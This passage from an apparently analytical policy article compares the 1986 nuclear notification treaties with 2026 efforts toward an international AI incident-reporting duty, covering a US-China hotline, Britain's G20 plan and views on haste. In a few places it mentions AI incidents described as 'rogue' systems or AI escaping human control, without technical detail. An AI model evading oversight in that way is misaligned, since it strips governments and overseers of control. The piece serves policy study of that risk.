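The second condition was a prepared text. The OECD's definition and reporting form place no duties on governments toward each other. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit. These would come from one government, whereas experts from 19 states worked on the 1985 notification guidelines. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the institute until August,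 thought fully developed standards would take years. A short text setting out a duty to warn would not need them, but Burnham's other principles probably would.

Among the conditions for quick agreement, AI diplomacy most clearly lacks a host. The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China and India, but no permanent staff to draft a text and no office to receive warnings around the clock. The IAEA's staff did the drafting in 1986, but British officials would have to do it for the G20. Britain presents itself as an honest broker, but the draft would still come from one of the governments negotiating. A Labour member of parliament told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

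Britain's technical expertise also depends on American goodwill, because the AISI can judge the most advanced models best if their developers give it early access. According to CNA, the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving that access, and lifted the block on 11 October. That was a concession to international oversight, but the administration could withdraw it.

The British plan has a fixed date, as the 1986 negotiations did, but governments would face milder consequences for missing it. G20 leaders discuss many subjects at their annual summit, so they can fail to agree on AI and still call the summit a success.

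### What a duty to warn would cost

The 1986 duties were easy for governments to take on, partly because they already received accident reports from their nuclear operators. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. Lee and Hedlin wrote in an October article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would have helped, an AI incident reporting act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress. The White House accord doesn't require reports to regulators either. A government task force is developing ways to report breaches and other AI incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

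They therefore argued that the companies' silence was a more urgent problem than the hotline. Even if both governments were sincere, Washington could answer a call from Beijing and have nothing to report because the companies had told it nothing. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the new channel will work soon.

China's government, by contrast, has wide authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator recently required them to test their models, make them traceable and guard against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share oversight, none specialises in AI safety, and it is unclear which would recognise a serious incident and decide to tell Washington.

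American testing is also short of money. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the federal centre that tests AI at 15 million dollars and that of the British institute at almost 90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. These amounts are small for governments of this size, so money is a minor obstacle compared with getting a law through Congress.

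Burnham's compact would impose heavier obligations than a duty to warn. Independent experts would assess private companies, and developers would have to keep their systems under human control, which may limit what they can build. These obligations make the compact closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took 25 months to negotiate, than to the notification treaty. If incident reporting stays in the same package, the dispute over independent assessment may delay it. The nuclear drafters avoided this problem by leaving reactor safety and compensation out of the 1986 texts.

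### What Washington and Beijing want

In May 1986 the Soviet Union needed to repair its reputation after Chernobyl. The United States is in the most similar position in 2026, because the best-known incidents came from American companies. It has been willing to open a channel with its main rival and to ask its companies for promises. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, though he has also said of AI that "we have to watch it".

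China has been more positive in public, though in general terms that commit it to little. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

Both governments also regard AI as a contest. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more room to approve talks with China. If Chan is right, the United States could become less willing to talk if China caught up. Chan called a treaty resembling arms control "very, very unlikely" for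 the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

Chan was discussing a grand bargain. An agreement to exchange warnings requires much less, and both governments have already accepted the idea between themselves. Other governments could ask to join, but neither power has said it would extend the channel to them. In 1986 the superpowers needed the IAEA's other members, because fallout could reach any of them and the public wanted a general solution. The two governments in 2026 mainly fear misunderstanding each other, which they can address bilaterally.

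Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the hotline "a step in the right direction." He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The hotline gives the two governments a channel for that assurance.

Middle powers have more to gain from a wider agreement. A person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that success would be a huge victory for them. These countries host few leading developers but can suffer the effects of AI incidents, as Australia did. They resemble Austria and Luxembourg in 1986, which pushed for the treaties but could not set the terms.

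### Should governments hurry?

The scientists who signed the open letter of 13 October think voluntary promises are not enough. Besides compulsory incident reports, they want advanced models to be initially kept disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight. CNA reports that signatories from 34 countries asked organisations to adopt strict containment standards immediately while governments work on a formal regime. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to go further and pause advanced AI development. She wrote that the pause "can't wait until 2027".

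Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, disagrees that new rules are needed. She told Reuters on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of rogue AI systems. Her view is easiest to defend within the EU, where developers already have to report incidents. The Act does not help Australia, because it requires nobody to warn governments outside the EU. The EU would also depend on goodwill for a warning if a model not covered by its rules attacked a European company from abroad.

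Yann LeCun's view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures supports another argument against hurrying to an agreement. Engineers can repair a badly built test environment without waiting for a treaty, and the White House accord is designed to make companies do so. This is a good argument against treating the incidents as proof that AI is escaping human control, but a weaker one against reporting, because a duty to warn does not depend on the cause.

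LeCun's view may matter more for the politics. If the incidents were ordinary security lapses and companies fix them, public attention will probably move on and the pressure for international rules will fade. The AISI described a more lasting problem in a letter that Burnham cited, writing that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Both could be right, since the AISI was writing about future systems and LeCun about what went wrong in 2026.

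The nuclear record also gives a reason to be wary of speed. The notification convention still has the undefined reporting threshold that its drafters accepted to finish on time, and the state where an accident happens still decides whether the accident meets it. An AI agreement written in a month could similarly let each government decide whether its own companies' failures are serious enough to report.

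But waiting can also leave states without a treaty. Governments produced none between 1982 and 1985, when they had time, whereas the weak text of 1986 gave the EU and the IAEA something to build on. A hurried AI agreement would do less damage if it covered few kinds of incident but named the state that must report each one, because later guidance could not easily repair a clause that left this unsettled.

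### Is there a crisis window?

The incidents did open a crisis window, a limited period in which governments accept measures they would otherwise refuse. In autumn 2026 an American administration that opposes international regulation of AI agreed to an incident channel with China and obtained safety promises from companies. Australia learned of a breach and planned a new regulator within about two months. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had gained importance since he took office in July.

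But the incidents have led only to arrangements that a government can make alone or with one partner. None of the five conditions in the nuclear case is fully present. Interest among the leading powers comes closest, but they are interested in warning each other rather than the world. The lack of a host organization has probably slowed agreement the most, since in July 2026 there was no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to order a draft. Britain's effort to use the G20 instead began two months later, and its target date is sixteen months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

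A multilateral treaty by 16 December is therefore out of reach. By November 2027 the G20 could plausibly adopt a text that mentions incident reporting, but it would more likely be a political commitment than a treaty, since Politico's sources expected the United States, China or both to resist a formal agreement. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. By then people in every member country had felt the damage from the crash, whereas AI has not yet caused damage felt in all of them.

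A worse incident could change this quickly. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, expects a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of them extremely severe, according to IBTimes UK. That is one person's forecast, but if he is right, governments would look for an existing text. The reporting rules Australia is writing and the standards Britain is preparing could then serve as the 1985 guidelines did, though neither yet covers when one government should warn another.
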